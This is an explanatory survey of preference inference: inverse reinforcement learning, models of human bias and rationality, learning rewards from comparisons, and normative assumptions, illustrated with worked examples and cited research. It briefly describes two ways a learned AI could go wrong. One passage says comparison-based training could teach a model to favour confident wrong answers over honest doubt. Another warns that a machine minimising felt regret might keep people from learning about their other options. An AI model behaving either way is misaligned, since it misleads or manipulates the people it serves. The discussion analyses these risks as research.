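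The weighted average was not always more accurate. When Nisan and Noti combined the evidence from both players in games where one player's gain was the other's loss, the smallest-regret method had a typical error of 1.7, compared with 1.9 for the weighted average. Averaging also did not remove the bias in the auctions, where it still tended to overestimate low values and underestimate the highest. The weighted average allows for people making costly mistakes less often than less costly ones, but low-value players consistently made a costly mistake.

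### People who are still learning what they like

The auction players could look up or calculate what a click was worth, but people often have to discover what they like, and their early choices may be poor evidence of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning.

Suppose a woman joins a film service and watches one of five genres each evening. Each genre gives her a fixed enjoyment between 0 and 1, which she learns only by watching it. The service sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. She is a *no-regret learner* if her total loss over T evenings, compared with watching her best genre every time, is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) is √T, she loses at most 10 over 100 evenings and at most 100 over 10,000, so the limit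 on her average loss per evening falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The service can do almost as well as she does by recommending whatever she watched the evening before. Its first recommendation is a guess and loses at most 1. After that, each recommendation loses what her previous choice lost, and those losses add up to at most f(T), so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If she chooses in several different situations, the service can repeat her last choice in each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

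This proves that the service can find her best genre, in the sense that its average loss shrinks to zero, but it does so by copying her. It can also make a single recommendation at the end, which is the genre she watched most. Over 10,000 evenings, she must have watched that genre at least 2,000 times. Her total loss is at most 100, so that genre can be at most 0.05 worse than her favourite.

The service may still know almost nothing about how much she likes the other genres. Suppose she happens to start with thrillers and watches nothing else. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0, but also if all five genres are worth 0.2. These two accounts differ by 0.8 on the value of thrillers, so any estimate of that value must be wrong by at least 0.4 under one of them. More evenings of thrillers will not reduce this error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use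 this argument to prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how strong a no-regret learner's preferences are.

The proof concerns the worst case. A viewer who tried every genre several times before settling on thrillers would have given the service some evidence of how strong her preferences are, but low regret does not require exploration. Those strengths matter when circumstances change. If the service loses its thrillers, one of these viewers will happily watch a comedy and the other will cancel her subscription.

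### Learning more from people who make mistakes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of how much she enjoys each genre. The estimates become accurate over time, but she still occasionally chooses worse genres. Those choices reveal how strongly she prefers one genre to another.

Suppose that over 1,000 evenings another viewer watches 600 thrillers, 300 comedies and 100 documentaries. Turning the Boltzmann formula around gives

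difference in value = ln(ratio of frequencies) ÷ β.

If β is 1, she values thrillers about 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies about 1.10 more than documentaries. The observer can recover only differences in value, so they have to set the total or average by convention.

To prove that this works, Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide the error in the frequencies into two parts. The first is due to chance: someone who watches comedies with a probability of 30% will rarely watch exactly 300 in 1,000 evenings. This part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. The second comes from her early misjudgements, which make up a shrinking share of the record as she learns. Small errors in the frequencies produce small errors in the inferred values, unless she watches a genre so rarely that a few viewings greatly change its inferred value.

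The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option, which could take a long time with thousands of films. The observer must also know β. If β were 2 instead of 1, the same viewing record would imply differences half as large.

Their results are the same whether the learner faces one situation repeatedly or several different ones:

| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Learner who becomes Boltzmann-rational |
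|---|---|---|
| The best action | possible | open |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with the same wants would choose each action | impossible | open |
| The strengths of preference | impossible | possible |

For the open cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the total error in the choice probabilities, by a standard measure, grows no faster than β√(nT) with n actions and one situation, and no faster than β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of situations and actions with several situations. They show that a method with a good guarantee for the probabilities would also give one for the best action.

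An observer who knows every value to within 0.05 can lose at most 0.1 by choosing the action that looks best. So in the case with one situation, the result for recovering all the strengths already implies that the average loss shrinks to zero after the learner has tried everything. The open question about finding the best action is whether the faster rate in the conjecture holds, without the extra error that rare actions cause.

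Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner is not a realistic model of limited human thinking, because she must eventually estimate every value perfectly. The result also depends on her mistakes following the Boltzmann formula. For example, if she watches documentaries only when her father visits, how often she watches them is better evidence of how often he visits than of her tastes.

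### Offering payments

An observer who can pay people for particular actions, as well as watch them, may learn how strong their preferences are even if they are no-regret learners. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a method for this in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. For a single person, it lowers the payment for the action that person has just chosen and raises the others, keeping the total constant. The average payments then approach the point where the person is indifferent between all the actions. If the viewer is indifferent when comedies pay 0.3 more than thrillers, she must like thrillers 0.3 more.

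This takes many rounds because a no-regret learner may respond slowly. Halving the error requires about four times as many rounds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. Their proof considers someone who always acts on slightly wrong values. If the resulting loss stays within the regret allowed, no observer can distinguish this small, consistent bias from a real preference.

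Nina's bias is large. In front of the doughnut shop, the doughnut looks worth 6 to her and the café looks worth 5, so she would be indifferent if she were immediately paid 1 for walking on. An observer who assumed that she had little regret would conclude that she valued the doughnut at 1 more than lunch, when lunch is really worth 6 more to her. The guarantee does not cover Nina, because she makes the same mistake every day and her average regret never shrinks.

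## How a wrong model of the chooser distorts the inferred goal

An observer who takes Nina for an optimal chooser will conclude that she prefers doughnuts, and an assistant that acts on this conclusion will keep buying them for her. The assistant then has a regret of its own:

assistant's regret = value of the best plan − value of the assistant's plan, both under the person's true reward function.

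This can be very different from the person's own regret. Suppose an assistant has watched someone take the short street and eat a doughnut every day, and now chooses lunch for them. If the assistant assumes that they choose optimally, it buys a doughnut. If it assumes that they halve future rewards, as Nina does, a doughnut worth only 4 is enough to explain their behavior, so the assistant takes them to the café by the short street.

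| Person | Own regret | Assistant's regret if it assumes optimal choice | Assistant's regret if it assumes present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina, for whom a doughnut is worth 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A doughnut lover, for whom it is worth 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

So an assistant can do nearly as much harm by imagining a bias as by missing one.

An error about what someone wants does not always lead to a loss. If the assistant thinks a doughnut is worth 9 to Nina instead of 4, it still takes her to the café and has no regret. If it thinks a doughnut is worth 10.1, it buys one, and its regret is 6. The effect of an error therefore depends on the options, which the observer may not know in advance. For this reason, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the inferred reward function itself. They point out that some situations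 would greatly amplify even a small difference between the inferred goal and the true one.

### Can a nearly correct model give the wrong goal?

Hong and colleagues consider an observer who assumes a particular planner and picks the goal that makes the person's recorded actions most probable. They measure how wrong the assumed planner is with a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

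model error = average of ln(actual probability of an action ÷ its probability in the model), over the actions the person takes.

The model error is zero when the model of the chooser is exactly right. A small model error provably does not guarantee a small error in the inferred goal.

In one of their examples, a person's choice is like setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer wants to know whether the person likes low settings or high ones, and assumes that they choose noisily, favouring the settings they like. Suppose this is right, except that people who want very low settings also have an odd attraction to a tiny band around 0.9. They land in the band less than once in a thousand times, so the model is almost perfect. But if the observer has seen only one setting and it falls in the band, they will infer that the person likes high settings, whereas someone who knew about the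 quirk would infer the opposite.

The general theorem covers any problem in which actions vary continuously, as the dial's settings do. For any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there could be a person for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. Nina is not an example, because she eats the doughnut every day and a model that expects her to walk on is badly wrong.

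They also give a condition under which the error stays limited. Roughly, as the numbers in the reward function change, the logarithm of each action's probability has to curve downwards, so that any action is good evidence for one range of goals and increasingly poor evidence for goals further away. A constant c measures how sharply it curves. Then, on average over the records the person might produce,

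squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × model error.

The condition rules out people whose preferences switch back and forth. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. They warn that an observer who relies on the bound without checking the condition could make a catastrophically bad inference and not know it.

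The bound applies to the squared error in the inferred goal, so improving the model reduces the possible error more slowly than one might expect. If c is 1, a model error of 0.02 allows an error of 0.2 in the goal. Halving that to 0.1 requires cutting the model error to a quarter, or 0.005.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give an upper limit on the model error when the observer is wrong about someone's discount factor. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is about 7.3 when the observer takes a discount factor of 0.89 to be 0.90. The model error is only about 1.4 when someone always takes the same action and the observer thinks they choose among the four at random, so the limit guarantees almost nothing about the small mistake in the discount factor.

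In their experiments on two tasks, however, a small error in the model of the person led to only a small error in the inferred goal. In the first task, simulated people crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a nearby stopping place worth 1. They moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and either underestimated that risk or were too impatient. In the second, simulated people steered a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was.

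Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten real people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the person whose goal the observer had to infer. As they moved the observer's model from a nearly perfect pilot towards the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the observer had only one number to infer, and the simulated person was a composite of ten.

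### Which wrong models are harmless

A reward function usually contains many unknown numbers, so a wrong model of the chooser can distort the inferred reward in more ways. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) place no restrictions on the reward function and ask which mistakes about the planner are tolerable when the observer has unlimited data.

Suppose the observer assumes the person uses planner f, but the person uses g. The observer will infer a reward function that produces the observed behaviour when combined with f. Skalse and Abate prove that, if f would lead to a good enough answer for people it describes correctly, the mistake is harmless exactly when, whatever the person wants, they act as f would for some equivalent goal. Equivalent goals can be defined as those that rank all policies in the same order, or only as those that have the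 same best policies.

Someone with a β of 2 behaves exactly like someone with a β of 1 whose rewards are all twice as large. An observer who wrongly assumes that the first person has a β of 1 will infer doubled rewards, which still rank every policy correctly.

If the observer needs only the best policies, the Boltzmann model can be much less accurate. Skalse and Abate's result implies that the person's choices can have almost any probabilities, provided that every action has some chance and the most likely action in each situation is the best one. Robin meets this requirement in front of the doughnut shop, since he walks on to the café five times in six. Nina does not, so the observer will infer a goal for which eating the doughnut is best.

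This analysis classes an inferred goal as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it treats a slight error like a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) grades errors by measuring the distance between goals. Comparing the reward numbers directly does not work. Multiplying all of Nina's rewards by a million changes the numbers enormously without changing what she wants. If her rewards are all tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers, but she then wants the opposite. The paper therefore uses a distance that first removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, and then puts both reward functions on a common scale. The distance is zero exactly when the two goals rank all policies in the same order.

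Skalse and Abate find that, by this measure, very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. They report that even if the model is only slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, or about what the person believes their actions will lead to, the error in the inferred goal is not guaranteed to be small.

This could happen with a habit that brings pleasure today and causes 1,000 units of harm tomorrow. Suppose that, by the person's own standards, tomorrow's rewards and harms count for 0.91 as much as today's, but present bias makes them act as if the figure were 0.90. If they are exactly undecided about the habit, today's pleasure must be worth 900 units. An observer who misses the bias will infer 910 and conclude that the habit does no net harm. It leaves the person 10 units worse off each time, which could be more than is at stake in any other decision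 they make that day. If tomorrow's harm were 100,000 units, the observer would overlook a loss of 1,000.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single goal fits the behaviour best, when many goals usually fit equally well, and for relying on an opaque condition without establishing how often it holds. Both criticisms seem fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits. But the two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues consider bounded rewards and, in their experiments, one unknown number, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. A wrong model can distort the inferred goal less when the observer already knows more about what someone might want.

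### The harm of overestimating rationality

A wrong β can be harmless, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that assuming too high a β can do serious harm, especially when the observer has seen only a few choices.

Suppose an observer thinks lunch is equally likely to be worth 6 more or 6 less to Robin than a doughnut. The observer sees him once, on a day when he eats a doughnut.

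| β the observer assumes | Odds that Robin prefers the doughnut |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.27 (correct) | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 403 to 1 |
| 2 | about 163,000 to 1 |

Every row gives the wrong answer because the observer happened to see a mistake. A few more lunches will correct the error if β is low, but with a high β the observer is already almost certain, and an assistant might act before seeing any more.

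Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a choice loses some amount by the person's true goal, then

probability of that choice, given the true goal ≤ exp(−β × amount lost).

The doughnut loses 6, so with a β of 1, the observer calculates that someone with Nina's true goal would choose it at most 0.25% of the time. With a β of 2, that falls to at most 0.0006%. The worse a mistake is for Nina, the more strongly the observer takes it as evidence that she wanted what she chose.

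They argue that setting β too low does much less harm. It makes the observer more cautious, which helps if the person makes mistakes. If the person never makes mistakes, the evidence still points in the right direction. They go slightly too far in claiming that the true goal is always among those that fit best in this second case. If someone always chooses the café, a stronger preference than their real one would fit their behaviour even better, though the observer would still be right about which option they prefer.

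A low β can still lead to bad decisions when the observer has to weigh one reward against another. Suppose the observer watches Robin for a long time and sees him choose the doughnut one time in six. Assuming a β of 1, the observer will infer that lunch is worth only 1.6 more to him than the doughnut, and an assistant will not take him on a detour to lunch that lowers his reward by 2. With a β of 0.1, the observer will infer a difference of 16, and the assistant will accept a detour that lowers his reward by 10. The true difference is 6, so both decisions are wrong. A wrong β is harmless only if it rescales all the rewards together, and here it does not rescale the effect of walking, which the observer already knows.

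Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to how simulated people pursued four known goals. They then inferred an unknown goal from five more pieces of feedback and measured the assistant's regret. When people made many mistakes, fitting β worked much better than assuming a β of 1. It also helped with some systematic biases, including present bias, although a correct model of the bias often worked much better still. For people who were too optimistic about their chances, fitting β made no difference.

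Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven real people, who moved through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the researchers learned from people's movements, but not what they learned from asking which of two routes was better, because people answered those questions almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit usually is. The method also requires people to pursue a goal the researchers have chosen, and Ghosal and colleagues accept that this may be difficult outside a laboratory.

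### When a bias reveals what someone wants

Bias can also make goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an observer who knows someone's bias can sometimes learn more about that person's goals than about an optimal chooser's.

In the doughnut example, suppose the observer knows all the walker's rewards except how much pleasure a doughnut brings. In front of the shop, an optimal chooser eats the doughnut if it is worth more than 10 in total. Nina gives the bad afternoon and the lunch half their weight, so she eats it if it is worth more than 3. If the observer is sure that the doughnut is worth between 0 and 9, an optimal chooser will always walk past, and the observer will learn nothing more about its value. Nina's choice will show whether that value is above or below 3.

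If instead the observer is sure that the doughnut is worth between 5 and 15, Nina will eat it whatever its exact value, so only the optimal chooser's behaviour will be informative. A known bias therefore makes goals easier to infer when it leads people with different goals to act differently where they would otherwise have acted alike, and harder to infer when it does the opposite.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they couldn't have independently known the true goals of real ones. They tested eight kinds of departure from optimal choice, including noise, impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random decision problems. With enough data, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses revealed more about the goals at some strength than optimal behaviour did. Many other strengths made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that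 biased people are usually easier to understand.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation where a driver joins a lane of traffic. The driver had one of four goals, which gave different weights to speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability the observer gave to the true goal | Similarity of the true goal to one inferred by another method (1 is a perfect match) |
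|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whichever of the four goals they had, so the observer did no better than guessing. The short-sighted drivers also merged if they cared little about speed, but they swerved off the road to overtake if they cared about it a lot.

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed that biased people were merely noisy, the inferences were sometimes worse than having no data. A random guess among four goals has a 25% chance of being right, but an observer with the wrong model may become confident of a false goal and give the true one a much lower probability. A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. When the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, the inferences were in many cases much better than when the observer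 assumed noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

It is therefore worth finding out whether Nina is present-biased, even if nobody can measure exactly how much. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from an optimal one. An observer with only a rough idea of Nina's bias can expect to avoid the worst errors, but not to learn more from her than if she had no bias.

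### Difficult decisions

People also reveal more about their preferences when they make decisions while unsure of the facts, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests are always conclusive, every doctor who wants to get it right will treat the same patients, so an observer cannot tell how bad each doctor thinks it is to miss a heart attack.

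When the tests leave some doubt, the best rule is to treat a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least

c = cost of unnecessary treatment ÷ (cost of unnecessary treatment + cost of a missed heart attack).

A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment should treat when the probability of a heart attack is 10% or higher. An observer can work out how the doctor weighs the two mistakes from the lowest probability at which the doctor treats.

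Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many decisions this takes. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the observer needs about 185 decisions to be 95% sure of knowing c to within 0.02. They prove that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. If few patients have probabilities close to the doctor's threshold, the observer needs proportionally more decisions, and if every case is clear, no number of decisions is enough.

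This also works for some doctors who do not choose optimally. Suppose a hurried doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best use of them. If the observer knows this, the number of decisions needed is about the same. If the observer does not know which measurements the doctor uses, they may still be able to work out both the measurements and the threshold, but this takes more data and some further technical assumptions.

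An observer cannot infer the doctor's goal precisely by assuming only that the doctor's mistakes do little harm. With evenly spread probabilities, a doctor whose true c is 0.10 but who starts treating at 0.12 loses only 0.0002 per patient, on a scale where the losses from the two mistakes add up to 1. An observer who allows that much regret cannot rule out any c between 0.10 and 0.14, even after a million patients. The same difficulty arises in inferring wants from a limit on regret. It is more useful to know how the doctor errs than to know that the errors do little harm.

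Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks every risk is twice what it is, and so treats patients once the true probability reaches 5%, when the right threshold is 10%. The observer will infer that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considers it nine times as bad. Uncertainty about the facts helps an observer infer what people want, but it also gives false beliefs more opportunity to affect what people do.

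### Asking people which behaviour is better

An observer can also show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Researchers who infer goals from such answers have usually assumed that people add up the rewards within each stretch:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(total reward in B − total reward in A)).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each stretch departs from the best behaviour. On this account, they compare sums of step regrets:

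probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(total step regret in A − total step regret in B)).

Suppose two films begin in front of the doughnut shop. In film A, the walker eats a doughnut, and it ends before the bad afternoon. In film B, the walker passes the shop, and it ends before lunch. The reward is 8 in A and 0 in B, so the first formula predicts that people will prefer A 99.97% of the time. The step regret is 6 in A and 0 in B, so the second formula predicts that they will prefer B 99.8% of the time. Most people who know about the lunch and the bad afternoon would probably choose B.

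The formulas also make different predictions for the two paths described earlier, which have the same total reward of −2 but regrets of 0 and 4. The formula that adds up rewards predicts an even split, while the one that compares regrets predicts that 98% of answers will favour the path with no regret.

Knox and colleagues prove that, if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons from them are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This is because a stretch of behaviour has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The proof does not guarantee that the reward function will show how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

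There is no such guarantee if people judge by total reward. Knox and colleagues identify three circumstances in which the inference can fail:

- People answer without any noise, so their answers show which total is larger but not by how much.
- Tasks can take different numbers of steps. An extra reward of 5 for every step makes no difference when people compare two stretches of equal length, but it could make dawdling the best policy.
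- Each stretch contains only one step. The answers then show nothing about how people weigh the present against the future.

To test which formula better describes real people, Knox and colleagues asked human judges to compare examples of behaviour in a grid world. The regret formula predicted the judges' answers better, and the goals inferred with it tended to lead to better policies. The result of every action in that grid world was certain, so the judges never had to choose between a good decision and a lucky one. For tasks that involve luck, the regret formula implies that people would rather see someone decline a bad lottery ticket than buy it and win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

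The regret formula also assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true where people have little expertise. A chess beginner, for example, might mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder. And if Nina judged the two films while feeling as she does in front of the shop, she would prefer the one with the doughnut. An observer using the regret formula would then infer that she wanted doughnuts, just as if they had watched her eat them. Asking for comparisons makes the inference depend on how well people judge instead of how well they act. This helped with the slippery controls, where judging was much easier than moving, but it may not help with a bias that affects both judgement and action.

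### Mistaking advantage for reward

Many systems that learn from comparisons use the first formula. In their 2023 follow-up, Knox and colleagues consider the case where people judge by regret instead. Such a system then learns each action's *advantage*, which is the negative of the step regret, and treats it as a reward.

In the doughnut example, the short street has an advantage of 0 at home and the long street has one of −1. At the shop, walking on has an advantage of 0 and the doughnut has one of −6. If we treat these advantages as rewards, walking past the shop is worth 0, taking the long street −1, and stopping for the doughnut −6. The true values are 9, 8 and 3, so each plan loses 9 and the order stays the same. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantages as rewards never changes which policies are best. They suggest that this helps to explain why the usual method works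 well even though it misdescribes how people judge.

The best action in each situation should have an advantage of exactly 0, but a system learns only an approximation. If it estimates some of these advantages slightly too high, a program that maximises their sum may collect points by going round in circles. For example, if a walk around the block totals +0.1, the program will keep repeating it and never reach lunch. A simpler program takes the action with the highest advantage at each step without adding up the advantages, so the walk's positive total does not affect its choice. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler use of the learned advantages.

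Advantages are also a poor record of what someone wants, because they depend on which options were available. Suppose the café closes. The best plan is now to take the short street and eat the doughnut, which is worth 3. An assistant that adds up the old advantages will still score this plan at −6, and will score taking the short street and walking past the shop at 0, so it will send the person to a closed café. That trip is worth −1, so the assistant's regret is 4. An assistant that had learned the rewards themselves could have worked out the new best plan.

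The distinction matters for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a common method, people compare replies, a system learns to score replies from those comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Knox and colleagues point out that this method treats each reply as a complete task. This amounts to setting the discount factor to zero and ignoring the rest of the conversation, which is odd because a reply affects what the user asks next.

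If people judge by regret, the method no longer needs that assumption. The scores are then advantages, which already account for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, so favouring the highest-scoring reply is correct. For example, a judge who sees that a clarifying question will lead to a better answer can prefer it to a hasty guess, even though the question gives the user nothing immediately. The training would be the same under either interpretation.

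To score a reply correctly under this method, the judges have to know what the best reply would have been and how the conversation would probably continue. If they can't tell that a confident answer is wrong, they will prefer it to an honest admission of doubt, and the system will learn to treat their mistake as something they want.

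## What separates a bias from a preference, and who may act on it

Nina eats a doughnut every day. An observer cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether this is a mistake, and needs a further assumption to call it one. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post that uses the planner-reward model, defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. An observer can apply the assumption at the start, by considering one pair more likely than the other, or later, by making an extra adjustment whenever a certain kind of evidence appears. Both methods give the same results, though one may be far easier to compute.

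No observation favours either pair, so the post treats these assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, and we can ask only whether that definition seems a good one. One reader objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no facts about value for such assumptions to get right or wrong. A moral realist could make the same assumptions and regard them as attempts to state those facts. Watching Nina would not reveal the facts either, so the observer has the same difficulty on both views.

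### Felt regret as evidence

A natural assumption is that the regret people feel about a choice shows what they really wanted. The post tests this on someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or a phone. This person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the phone.

Most of us would conclude that they prefer the sword. But speaking is also an action, and a person might find it rewarding to say one thing or the other for reasons of their own. Let α be how much more the sword is worth to them than the phone. Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" brings them β whatever the gift is, plus γ if it is the sword or δ if it is the phone. If they always choose the best action, what they said implies that

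β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0.

If they are anti-rational, meaning that they always choose the worst action, both signs are reversed. Neither condition mentions α, because the person did not choose the gift. The behaviour therefore fits four accounts:

| | Prefers the sword | Prefers the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | wants to tell the truth, and does | wants to mislead, and does |
| Anti-rational | wants to mislead, and fails | wants to tell the truth, and fails |

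Assuming that felt regret is truthful removes the right-hand column, but it does not rule out the anti-rational person who loves the sword, wants to lie about it and mistakenly tells the truth. The assumption also gives only the sign of α. If Nina says every afternoon that she wishes she had gone to the café, we learn that her regret is above zero, but not that it is 6.

Observing more behaviour can help once the assumption is in place. If the person acts to make the sword more likely and later says they are happy with it, they look rational, but if they try to avoid the sword and then say they wanted it, they look anti-rational. Someone could still claim that the person is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but this requires a more complicated planner and looks more contrived each time the experiment is repeated with a new gift. So a preference for simple explanations,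 which cannot separate goals from biases on its own, becomes useful when combined with a normative assumption.

People do not always mean what they say about gifts. They may be talking to a beloved but formal aunt who has just handed them the phone, or thinking of a different present. An observer who allows for this needs to know when to believe them, and a long list of exceptions removes most of the benefit of simplicity. Another reader of the post imagined a person who regrets every choice, and whose regret would therefore be no evidence of their preferences.

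The post suggests asking people when expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. Either would help, but an observer would have to assume that the answers or signs were reliable. The post also warns against relying on felt regret alone, since this could produce a machine that merely minimises that feeling, for example by making sure people never learn how their other options would have turned out.

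### Looking inside the decision

Another possibility is to examine how people reach their decisions. For Alice, the poker player who may want either to win Bob's money or to let him win, Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs. The first calls if the cards suggest that her chance of winning is above one half. The second calls if Bob's behaviour suggests that her chance is below one half.

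Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only the pair of tens beats Alice, so the first program calculates a 99.9% chance that she wins and calls. If the second program estimates her chance at 20% because Bob is betting confidently, it also calls. Anyone who can read the programs and knows what their numbers represent can tell which Alice wants the money.

Finding that out can bring back the original problem. Suppose the number the second program calculates from Bob's behaviour tends to be high in hands Alice loses and low in hands she wins. It might be her estimate of the chance of *losing*, so that she calls when she expects to win and wants the money. Or it might be her estimate of the chance of winning, which is poor because she misreads people, so that she calls when she expects to lose and wants Bob to win. We could choose the first account by assuming that people's beliefs are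 mostly accurate. That is sensible, but it is another normative assumption.

Human brains may be harder to interpret than Alice's programs. Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, people label a few clear cases, such as "anchoring in this experiment is a bias", and a learning program learns from these roughly what a bias is. It can then read psychology papers and novels as information about what people want, rather than as more behaviour to predict.

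On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labelled examples to separate them. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. A program that had learned from the labelled examples would make large errors as soon as it met an unlabelled case. Making the program more intelligent would not help, because the categories would be badly defined.

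### Choices made in good conditions

A reader of Armstrong's post proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a smoker disapproves of smoking but smokes anyway, and the smoker's wants stay the same throughout, then either the smoking or the disapproval must be biased. People's actions are also more impatient than their stated preferences. The comparison shows where to look for a bias, but we still have to decide whether the action or the approval is at fault, and a bias that affects both won't show up.

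Many economists trust the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to reconstruct these choices *preference purification*. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes several versions, including one by the economists Bernheim and Rangel for people whose choices are inconsistent.

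Bernheim and Rangel separate the options a person chooses between from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that should not matter, such as where a dish stands on a counter. One option counts as better for the person than another if they prefer it under all conditions. If their preference changes with the conditions, neither option counts as better. To leave fewer pairs unranked, the analyst may discard choices people made when they could not pay attention, process the information or carry out their intentions.

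In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already had the mug typically asked for $7.12 to sell it. Suppose one person has both valuations and sells a mug for $5. Her regret is 0 by the first valuation and $2.12 by the second. Bernheim and Rangel's rule implies that the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but it doesn't rank the mug against $5. Owning a mug doesn't seem to impair her reasoning, so there is no obvious reason to discard either valuation.

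Nina's case looks easier. She chooses the doughnut when she is in front of the shop, but the café when she has to order a day ahead. If we discard the choice at the shop because of the temptation, we conclude that she prefers the café and that her doughnuts are mistakes. But someone could discard the advance order instead, arguing that she cannot imagine a fresh doughnut a day ahead, and her regret would then be 0. Most people would discard the choice at the shop, but they might hesitate over another experiment, in which workers chose a snack to eat a week later. The workers picked unhealthy snacks more often if they were asked late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Hunger may have distorted their judgement or reminded them what being hungry is like.

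People's own verdicts are not a fixed standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research which found that people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions.

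Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This assumption gives more weight to decisions someone has thought about for longer. It also counts against the hypothesis of the anti-rational lover of swords, since limited resources do not explain why anyone would reliably do the worst thing possible. They present the assumption as a normative standard as well as a description, because it tries to interpret people as rational while forgiving their mistakes. One objection is that an analyst who can choose how much effort thinking takes can excuse almost anything.

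### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

Preference purification assumes that beneath people's errors there is a chooser with settled, consistent preferences, whom Infante and colleagues call the *inner rational agent*. They deny that this assumption holds for many ordinary choices. They do accept that people make clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity, where everyone agrees that a lower price is better.

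Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. If Joe acquired perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control but stayed the same in every other way, he would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. They know of no argument that these facts must determine a single right choice. If the facts don't, this perfected Joe could still take whatever is at the front, as ordinary Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

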